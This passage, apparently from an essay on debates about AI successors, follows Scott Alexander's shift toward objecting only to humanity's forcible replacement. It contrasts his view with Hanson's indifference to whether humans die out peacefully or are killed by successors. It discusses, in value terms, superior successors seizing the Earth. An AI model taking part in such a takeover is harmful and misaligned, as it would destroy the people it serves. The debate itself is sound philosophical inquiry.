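Alexander did not expect people to avoid the choice by merging with AI. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of human grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but after that the humans added nothing.

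By 2024 Alexander was asking for much less than he had when he defended provincial values in his review. He no longer required successors to share his tastes, or even to make art he could understand, but he still objected to replacement by force. If advanced, conscious aliens came to kill us and take the Earth, he would want humanity to fight back, and he thought this was no more prejudiced than it was racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. Hanson's rating of 4.9 is the same whether humans die out because they stop having children or because their successors kill them. Alexander thought that successors who would kill us had already shown that they were "not as superior to us as they think".
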